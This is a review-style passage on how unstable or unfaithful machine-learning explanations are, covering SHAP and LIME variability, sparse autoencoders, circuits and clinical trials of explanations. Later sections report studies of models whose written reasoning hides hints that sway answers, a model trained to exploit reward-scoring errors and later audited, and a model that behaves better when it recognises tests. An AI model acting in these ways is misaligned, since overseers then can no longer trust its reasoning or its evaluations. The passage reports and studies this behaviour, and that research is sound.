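Hwang and colleagues compared how much retraining and SHAP's own sampling change its explanations. They retrained each model while keeping SHAP's settings fixed, then kept the model and reran SHAP with new backgrounds. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement between explanations on the small datasets (392 patients and 988 loan applicants), while sampling caused more on the datasets with about 45,000 people. A hospital with a few hundred patients may therefore gain little from running SHAP for longer.

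The differences can be large when developers also change the type of model. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) trained many models on each of 23 datasets and examined those that were more accurate than a standard random forest. For about a third of the datasets, the random forest's most important feature was missing from the top three in almost all of these models. For another third, they found no such model in the time available. Datasets in which several features carry the same information were more susceptible to these changes.

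This variation can be correct, as in the case of the lender whose two income figures always agree. A model that uses only the tax return should get a different explanation from one that uses only the employer's figure, and a method that gave both the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of them. But neither explanation shows whether tax returns predict repayment better than employers' figures.

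In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) proposes a standard for models whose outputs people treat as measurements. A measurement is stable if all acceptable versions of the model give roughly the same value for the same observations, in every setting where the measured quantity keeps its meaning. Acceptable versions include models produced by running the same procedure again or on a new sample of data.

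Žliobaitė showed that two models can do about equally well on the usual tests and still differ systematically. Both were linear models trained to estimate air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. They had similar errors, including on later data, their uncertainty estimates were about equally accurate, and noise in the inputs harmed them about equally. Yet the difference between their temperature estimates varied systematically with the true temperature. Averages had hidden this pattern, much as two thermometers can have the same average error if one reads high in summer and the other in winter.

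Žliobaitė calls stability a precondition for interpreting a model with post hoc methods, and recommends training several models and comparing them. Requiring stability seems right when the explanation is meant to tell us about temperature or disease. It is too strict when an applicant wants to know why a particular model refused a loan, since that model behaves in a definite way whatever other models do. The experiment is also a single case with sensors chosen to differ, so it shows that the standard tests can miss instability but not how often they do.

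### Intervals, ranks and sets of models

Fixing the random seed is the easiest way to make an explanation repeatable, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. In the example with income and debt, the lender would print the same list every time, but 24% of possible seeds would give the wrong order.

An interval is more informative because it shows when the order of the features is uncertain. With 100 draws, the 95% intervals overlap, at about 0.14 to 0.30 for income and 0.10 to 0.26 for debt. With 2,500 draws, they narrow to about 0.20 to 0.24 and 0.16 to 0.20 and no longer overlap.

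When there is no simple formula for the error, an analyst can use the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, and recomputes the explanation. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that this can reuse stored model outputs, so it needn't take much computation. But the interval reflects only variation in what the analyst resampled, so a bootstrap of LIME's altered copies doesn't show how the explanation would change if the developers retrained the model.

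People mostly read explanations as ranked lists, so several researchers measure the stability of the ranking instead. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME $R$ times and averages the rank correlation $\rho$ over all pairs of runs:

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\bigl(\xi^{(a)},\xi^{(b)}\bigr),$$

where $\xi^{(a)}$ is the list of scores from run $a$. A value of 1 means that every run gave the same order. This average can hide the changes that matter most to users. If two runs rank twenty features identically except that the top two swap places, their correlation is still 0.998.

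Conti and colleagues estimate the distribution of each feature's score over many runs, then find the longest list of top features whose distributions are clearly separate from one another. Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure is similar, but it also limits the chance of confirming a wrong rank. It tests the top-ranked feature, then the second, and stops when it can't confirm a rank. In their experiments, the share of runs with a wrongly confirmed rank never exceeded the limit they had set. If the procedure confirmed only the first two ranks, a lender could send those two reasons instead of the usual four.

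Allen and colleagues review methods for calculating confidence intervals for a feature's overall importance. One common measure of importance is the increase in error when developers retrain the model without the feature. If leaving out blood pressure raises the error by 0.03 on average over 400 new patients, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.01 and the interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.05. Like the remove-and-retrain test of heatmaps, this measure ignores any information that other features can replace, so the intervals for the lender's two income figures would both be narrow and centered near zero even if income were the best predictor of repayment.

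A better way to deal with this is to report results for a set of good models. Allen and colleagues suggest trying many types of model and checking whether their interpretations agree, which is easier with importance measures that apply to any model. If the tax return accounts for anything between none and all of the effect of income, depending on the model, the report should give that range. A scientist would then know that the data don't settle the question. The range still depends on which models the analyst tried and how much loss of accuracy they accepted.

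### Stable explanations can be false

None of these remedies shows that an explanation is true. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps are very stable, but they barely changed even when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's parameters. SHAP users often replace a large background with a few typical cases, one for each cluster in the data. Hwang and colleagues found that this reduced the variation between runs, but the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. The scores varied less between runs because they were calculated relative to the typical cases instead of the full data.

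Agreement between explanation methods has the same weakness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model to increase this agreement, and treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust. Such training may produce models that are easier to explain, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence that the methods are right, just as two witnesses are less convincing if they prepared their statements together.

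### Choosing the favourable explanation

When several explanations are available, an analyst can report the one that suits them. Sharma and colleagues call this X-hacking. It is the equivalent of p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only those that reach statistical significance.

An analyst may get a preferred explanation just by repeating the random draws. A lender who would rather not give income as the main reason has a 24% chance of seeing debt come first in any one run, and about a 75% chance of seeing it at least once in five runs. Choosing the method, baseline and model gives far more freedom, and each choice may be easy to defend by itself. In data on heart disease, Sharma and colleagues found several models that were more accurate than their random forest but reversed the apparent effect of height, and an analyst could publish one of these without saying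 anything false.

An honest analyst who sees a strange explanation may look for a bug, change a setting and stop once the result makes sense, but not run the same checks on an explanation that looked sensible from the start. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that people can also deliberately make explanations misleading without changing the model's predictions.

Intervals and rank tests offer little protection against selective reporting, because an analyst can calculate them correctly for the one analysis that gets published. Fields that suffered from p-hacking responded by asking researchers to register their analyses in advance. A lender could commit to a method, a baseline and a number of draws before seeing any applicant's explanation, and keep a record of every model it considered. An auditor could then rerun the analysis with other reasonable choices and check whether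 the reasons in the letter change.

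## Do methods that look inside neural networks fare better?

Feature scores mostly describe how a model's output depends on its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes between input and output. They can read every number inside the network and change any of them, which might give their explanations a firmer basis. Most of this work so far is on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, rather than on models that read X-rays or score loans.

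### What each method can establish

Probes, which are simple classifiers, test whether a network's internal activity contains particular information. Suppose a lender's network never receives applicants' sex, and an auditor wants to know whether the network has reconstructed it from other information. The auditor records one layer's activity for 1,000 applicants, trains a probe on 800 of them to predict sex from that activity, and tests it on the other 200. If the probe does much better than guessing, that layer contains information about sex.

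Even if a probe can read information from a layer, the network may not use it. Suppose the layer has two units, $h_1$ for income and $h_2$ for sex, and the network's output is $3h_1+0h_2$. A probe could read sex perfectly from $h_2$, but changing $h_2$ would never change a decision.

The auditor has to choose a concept before training a probe. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for concepts without being told what to look for. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units, and that it can hold more concepts than it has units because only a few are active at once. An SAE approximates a layer's activity $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

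$$x\approx\hat x=\sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where almost all the $z_j$ are zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the directions $d_j$, and the encoder that computes the $z_j$ from $x$, to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers call each direction a feature, although it is a pattern inside the network rather than an input such as income.

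An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually get a language model to label them. The model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's auto-interpretability score. A label such as "legal citations" describes when a feature is active. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers have to change the feature's activation and see whether the output changes.

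Circuit discovery relies on interventions of this kind. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives an example with the prompts "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", which need a singular and a plural verb respectively. The researcher runs the model on the singular prompt but gives one internal connection the value it had for the plural prompt. If this makes a singular verb less likely, the connection matters. The connections with the largest effects form the circuit.

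To test the circuit, the researcher holds every other connection at its value for the plural prompt. Let $Q$ be the change in the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural verb when the prompt switches from plural to singular. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}.$$

If $Q$ is 1.2 for the whole model and 0.9 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. A faithfulness close to 1 is evidence that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on these prompts.

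Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Anyone can read it without access to the network's internals. But the model generates this text, so by itself it supports only claims about the reasoning written there, not about what the model used to reach its answer.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

As described earlier, probes can detect sentiment even in a network with random parameters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs have the same problem. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters, then scored 100 features from each SAE. As a control, they gave every token a new random representation each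 time it occurred, so no feature could consistently correspond to a particular word.

The control scored close to chance, but in many settings SAEs on the random copies got auto-interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs on the trained models. The gap between the two was wider for the smallest models.

These descriptions may be correct. Even a random network represents the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on the word "small", and a language model can describe it correctly. But this doesn't show that the network has learned the concept. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random copies mostly responded to only one or a few. So SAEs may well find learned concepts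 in trained networks, but a high average score isn't evidence that they have.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activity generated from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. One design recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. Missing the rare directions is a serious weakness if the purpose is to find rare but dangerous behaviour.

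They also trained SAEs on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, while restricting what the SAEs could learn. In one baseline, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. These SAEs had an average auto-interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The restricted SAEs also did about as well on a test of causal editing, in which researchers try to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

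This baseline is only partly random, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$). When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the causal editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. The frozen SAEs still matched ordinary ones, at 0.70, on identifying a concept from a single feature. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance. The standard tests therefore detect some of what SAEs learn, although an SAE can pass several of them without learning much.

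### Many circuits for one behaviour

Interventions might do better, since they test what a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

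They found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Logical operations could be assigned to each circuit's units in an average of 536 ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose behaviour under intervention matched each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

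Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units, so there are fewer than 45,500 fundamentally different accounts of how the network computes XOR. But someone who found one and stopped looking would have had no reason to suspect there were others. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that exhaustive searches also find many incompatible explanations in random networks.

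One reason for this is redundancy. In the two-unit network described earlier, either unit could produce the output by itself. Large networks can also have several pathways that could each produce the same output, and when researchers switch one off, others may compensate. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect. A component may therefore be part of the mechanism even if removing it changes nothing. An engineer who deletes a circuit for an unwanted behaviour can't assume the behaviour has gone.

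These are toy networks, and nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why. That seems fair, since larger networks have more room for redundancy.

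### SAE features change between training runs

SAE training starts from random values, so researchers can check whether a second run finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature from one run with its best counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. The two runs shared 42% of features for an SAE with about 33,000 features on a small Pythia model, and 30% for one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

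At least some of the features that failed to reappear were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other run had no similar feature. Even with nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Their SAEs had only 16,384 features, which probably explains part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlap less.

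The average also does not show that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words.

Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the network's activity, just as two surveyors can describe the same field with different axes. An SAE may therefore be a reliable guide to the region but not to the particular features it divides the region into, which are what researchers label and show to people. A practical remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs this way, and these SAEs reconstructed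 the activity almost as well as ordinary ones.

More training data also helps, but reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, doesn't show how much is needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But in one design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched a feature in the reference, and with 50 million tokens, 29% did. A developer who stopped when reconstruction looked good would have an SAE whose features would mostly change with more training data.

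### Circuits change with the data and the wording

Circuits have similar problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate and traces the sources of its variation. A connection's effect varies considerably from prompt to prompt, even when researchers calculate it exactly. Exact calculation is slow, so most researchers use gradient-based approximations, which add error. They then average each connection's estimated effect across prompts and keep the connections whose averages are above a cutoff. If many connections are close to the cutoff, small changes in the averages can replace a large part of the circuit.

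Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts, paraphrased them and changed the analyst's settings, such as whether to combine scores by the mean or the median. They found that circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit varies.

Wu and colleagues reduced one part of this variation with a method that calculates the effect of each connection more carefully. When they drew new prompts of the same form, its circuits were at least as consistent as those of the leading method, and often more consistent.

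Changing the form of the prompts, however, did change the circuits. In GPT-2, the circuits for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Each circuit may be correct for its own template, in which case averaging over templates would produce a mixture that is correct for neither group. Since people can phrase a request in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. A circuit for refusing dangerous requests, for example, might be of little use for predicting how the model responds to a request in an unfamiliar form.

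Poor faithfulness on a single prompt is less worrying, because it can be an artifact of the formula. Suppose that switching prompts changes the whole model's output by only 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.10. Faithfulness is then 0.10/0.02 = 5, which looks very poor, although the two changes differ by only 0.08.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding something to a question that they know will influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice.

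Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in only 39%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

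The test is also a somewhat unfair measure of written reasoning, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. But on a long calculation, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer. Researchers can check whether it does by inserting a mistake into the steps and seeing if the answer changes.

A model's written reasoning is better evidence when it mentions an influence than when it doesn't. If a model writes that it will choose the answer the professor prefers, the reader has a good reason to investigate. But if the reasoning never mentions an applicant's nationality, a lender can't use that to show that the model ignored it.

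### Comparisons with simpler methods

An unstable explanation of a network's internals could still help people do something they couldn't do otherwise, so several groups have compared SAEs with simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that use SAE features with ordinary probes on more than 100 classification tasks, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data and mislabelled examples. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

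Korznikov and colleagues cite two more negative results from 2025. The first comes from AxBench, a benchmark of methods for detecting concepts in language models and for steering the models, which means changing their behaviour by altering their internal activity. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked better than any of the internal methods. For detection, SAEs did worse than simple methods such as the difference between average activity on texts with the concept and on texts without it. In the second, a Google DeepMind team trying to detect harmful requests found that ordinary linear probes did better than probes on SAE features, especially on kinds of requests that weren't in the training data. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

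All of these comparisons use concepts that researchers had already chosen and labelled, which gives ordinary probes an advantage because they train directly on the labels. The results are a good reason not to use an SAE to monitor for something known in advance, but they don't show how well SAEs find things that nobody has thought to label, which is what SAEs are meant to do.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that SAEs may help to uncover mislabelled examples and other defects in a dataset. It also describes a project called Sieve, in which engineers improved a language model's performance on a coding task by adjusting SAE features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. But the paper also reports that steering can work on some inputs and fail on others. For example, a feature connected with refusing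 requests, found in chat conversations, didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

### Finding hidden flaws before release

A blind exercise comes closer to testing whether investigators can discover an unknown problem. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting known errors in the systems that score models' responses during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

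The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. The fourth team had neither the training data nor the parameters, so the comparison can't show how much the internal analysis contributed. A better experiment would give every team the same data and let only half of them use internal methods.

Developers have also used these methods on models they were about to release. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal activity associated with recognising that a situation was an artificial test. When its researchers suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that the model's good behaviour in those tests depended partly on recognising them, which an assessor who only read its responses could have missed. But suppressing internal activity can have side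 effects, so we can't infer from this experiment exactly how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

In both examples, researchers used internal analysis together with other evidence, and could check what it suggested by looking at the model's behaviour.

### How much rigour to demand

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a form of model evaluation if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a test or intervention could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that it holds when someone repeats the analysis or uses somewhat different inputs. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

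Their example is a model that translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish and has to choose a gender. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, a unit that is active for these sentences could represent "doctor" or "male", and only "doctor" would be evidence of bias. New sentences can distinguish the two, because a "doctor" unit would be active for a female doctor but not a male nurse, and a "male" unit would do the reverse.

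Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods by these standards. One family, concept bottleneck models, predicts concepts that experts chose and then bases the output on them.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

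None of these methods meets all three standards. The verdicts are judgements about whole families of methods, and some are debatable. The "no" for SAEs seems too harsh for the features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in nearly every run. Probes get a "yes" for reproducibility, but a probe can also succeed reproducibly on a random network, so reproducibility means little unless the other standards are also met.

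A common reply is that partial, task-specific insight already has value. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic position that an explanation needn't be the only valid one if it helps people predict or control the model. They give the example of a dispute about a method for locating concepts in a network. Critics pointed out that the method's interventions could work by activating normally dormant pathways, so the explanation might misrepresent how the network usually operates. Defenders replied that the explanation still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Paulo and Belrose similarly see sparse autoencoders as a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a list of the features it truly uses.

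This reply is convincing when people can check the result. An engineer who adjusts a feature to stop a model from inventing citations can count the invented citations before and after, so it doesn't matter much whether another SAE would have found the same feature.

An unreliable method is much less useful for showing that a model lacks a flaw than for finding one. Paulo and Belrose note the hope that listing all of a model's features might let researchers verify that it will never lie. That would require a complete list, and an SAE that misses most of the features found by a second run can't provide one. An assessor can check a suspicious feature by testing the model, but learns very little when the method finds nothing, because the flaw may be among the features that this run missed.

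## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Doctors might benefit from an explanation even if nobody can prove that it is faithful or stable. A large number of medical experiments test this directly, but many compare doctors who see an AI's prediction and its explanation with doctors who see neither. Any improvement could then come from the prediction alone. To find out what the explanation contributes, researchers have to compare doctors who see both with doctors who see only the prediction.

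### What the reviews count

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and decisions improved in 23 of the 34 that measured them. Of the other eleven, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found worse decisions.

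Most of the studies were weak, however. About two thirds had ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk, partly because they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk.

A more serious problem is that the total for decisions combines studies whose baseline was AI without explanations and studies whose baseline was no AI. In one study that the review counts as positive, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. So the prediction added 5.2 percentage points. The heatmap added another 0.8, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made because of it were wrong.

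Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, get closer to the right comparison. They reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and 13 of these tested whether explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. That is a success rate of 38%, much lower than the 68% in the other review. Counting studies can hide small benefits, though, because a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one.

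### Heatmaps, examples and concepts

Ud Din and colleagues found that results varied with the kind of explanation. Clinicians generally viewed heatmaps and other feature attributions favorably, but these explanations, which 37 of the 51 studies used, rarely improved their diagnoses in the more rigorous studies. Explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases or counterfactual images, and on clinical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks, had more consistently positive results.

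The evidence for this difference is thin. The best-designed study of examples randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Those who saw counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts, and there was no group without explanations. In a smaller study, 16 readers who saw similar past cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the largest study of concepts, 46 clinicians in six hospitals judged the explanations useful in about three quarters of cases, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions.

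Three studies of prostate MRI come closest to a direct comparison of different kinds of explanation. In two, each with ten radiologists, heatmaps and similar explanations gave no benefit. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on concepts, and their scoring of the scans improved. The studies had different designs, so the kind of explanation may not be the reason their results differed.

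### Adding an explanation to a prediction

Two studies of skin cancer used similar explanations and reached different conclusions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They did this first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and outlined them on the image.

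The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician diagnoses correctly. It was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well. The last increase was not significant.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and a more accurate model, and showed them only the explanation in which the model had most confidence. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation as well (P = 0.013). Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight moles, so the average gain was less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

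These results conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a true benefit of one or two percentage points. The published P-values imply 95% intervals for the gain of roughly −1 to 3 points in the 2024 study and 0.6 to 5 points in the 2025 study.

Some of that benefit may come from the order of the phases. Everyone in the 2025 study first diagnosed the images with the AI but without explanations, then saw the same images in the same order with explanations, on average three weeks later. The researchers argue that doctors have a poor memory for medical images, but the dermatologists could still have become more familiar with the task or paid more attention the second time. If half of them had seen the explanations first, the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations. In the 2024 study, the last phase also displayed the model's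 confidence, so the explanation wasn't the only change.

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to groups. Thirty-one medical geneticists tried to recognise genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. They diagnosed each face unaided and then saw it again with the AI's prediction. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw explanations, which consisted of a heatmap and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points among the 18 geneticists who saw only predictions and by 3.1 points among the 13 who also saw explanations. Chance could easily explain this difference.

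The researchers deliberately included photographs that the AI got wrong. On these, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups, so the explanations did not protect the geneticists from bad advice. The explanations may have helped with confidence, which rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong in the group that saw them. But with only 13 people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

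In the same study, the geneticists rated the usefulness of the heatmaps at −0.44 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2, and most of those who commented on the version with explanations said it hadn't helped. Ud Din and colleagues describe the study as showing high satisfaction with the explanations, which is another reason to treat the totals in the review with caution.

Heatmaps can also reduce accuracy when people see them before the AI's diagnosis. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and students. Participants gave an initial answer, then saw a heatmap, then the AI's diagnosis. On X-rays with an abnormality, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after the heatmap and rose to 72% after the diagnosis. Because the heatmap came first, the study didn't measure what a heatmap adds to a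 diagnosis. The heatmaps may have misled people because a bright patch alone doesn't show whether the AI classified that area as fractured or normal.

### Biased models and faulty explanations

People often justify explanations by arguing that a doctor who sees that a model is relying on the wrong thing can overrule it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and X-rays. Some of the advice the clinicians received came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, so attentive clinicians could have noticed that the models were unreliable.

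The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 when shown with heatmaps. The difference of about 2 points was not significant. The heatmaps might have helped slightly, but they did not prevent most of the drop in accuracy.

Two experiments that Ud Din and colleagues discuss suggest that explanations do not protect clinicians from bad AI advice. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heatmaps did not make them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions, even with numerical details added. Explanations can't work as a safeguard if doctors don't look harder when something is wrong, and in the other experiment, an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

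He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried the reverse in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, attaching faulty explanations to a model's ordinary advice. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from the recommendations of three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw which facts about the patient had influenced the AI. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

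For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the features and their scores so that the explanations made no medical sense, and didn't tell the clinicians. Clinicians who ignored these explanations could have done as well as with the AI's dose alone, but the benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. So the clinicians were reading the explanations, but many didn't manage to disregard the bad ones. It is hard to say how much worse their doses became, because the researchers' measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, and it is reasonable to lose confidence when an explanation makes no sense.

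During development of the study's ordinary explanations, experts reviewed the scores, and engineers added constraints to prevent explanations that contradicted medical knowledge. For one patient, blood sugar had risen after a cut in insulin, and the original explanation counted this combination as a reason for a lower dose. The experts considered that wrong, and the constraint changed the score from negative to positive. But the original explanation may have been accurate, because the model itself may have been making that mistake. Correcting the explanation without correcting the model makes the explanation more plausible, but could hide an error that a doctor needs to see.

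### The gap between trust and accuracy

Explanations affect how clinicians feel about an AI more than how well they use it. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%, in relative terms, while their accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. The clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often, and their agreement with its mistakes rose from 63% to 68%, although the latter increase was not significant.

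Plausibility seems to account for some of the trust. In the first phase, the clinicians had marked the features they based their own diagnoses on. When they later agreed with the AI's diagnosis, they trusted it slightly more if its explanation named the same features. The correlation was only 0.09, so other factors mattered more. The model's confidence wasn't one of them, since average trust was practically the same for high- and low-confidence predictions.

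Clinicians' opinions of their own understanding are also unreliable. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they had understood an explanation. This undermines many of the favourable results in their review, including the finding that clinicians considered explanations useful in 20 of the 22 studies that explicitly assessed usefulness.

Explanations don't always increase clinicians' trust. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy but left trust unchanged. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of clinicians' attitudes, in which explanations increased trust or similar attitudes in four, decreased them in three and had no effect in three. A decrease can be desirable, as in two of those studies, where explanations of incorrect advice made clinicians trust the AI less.

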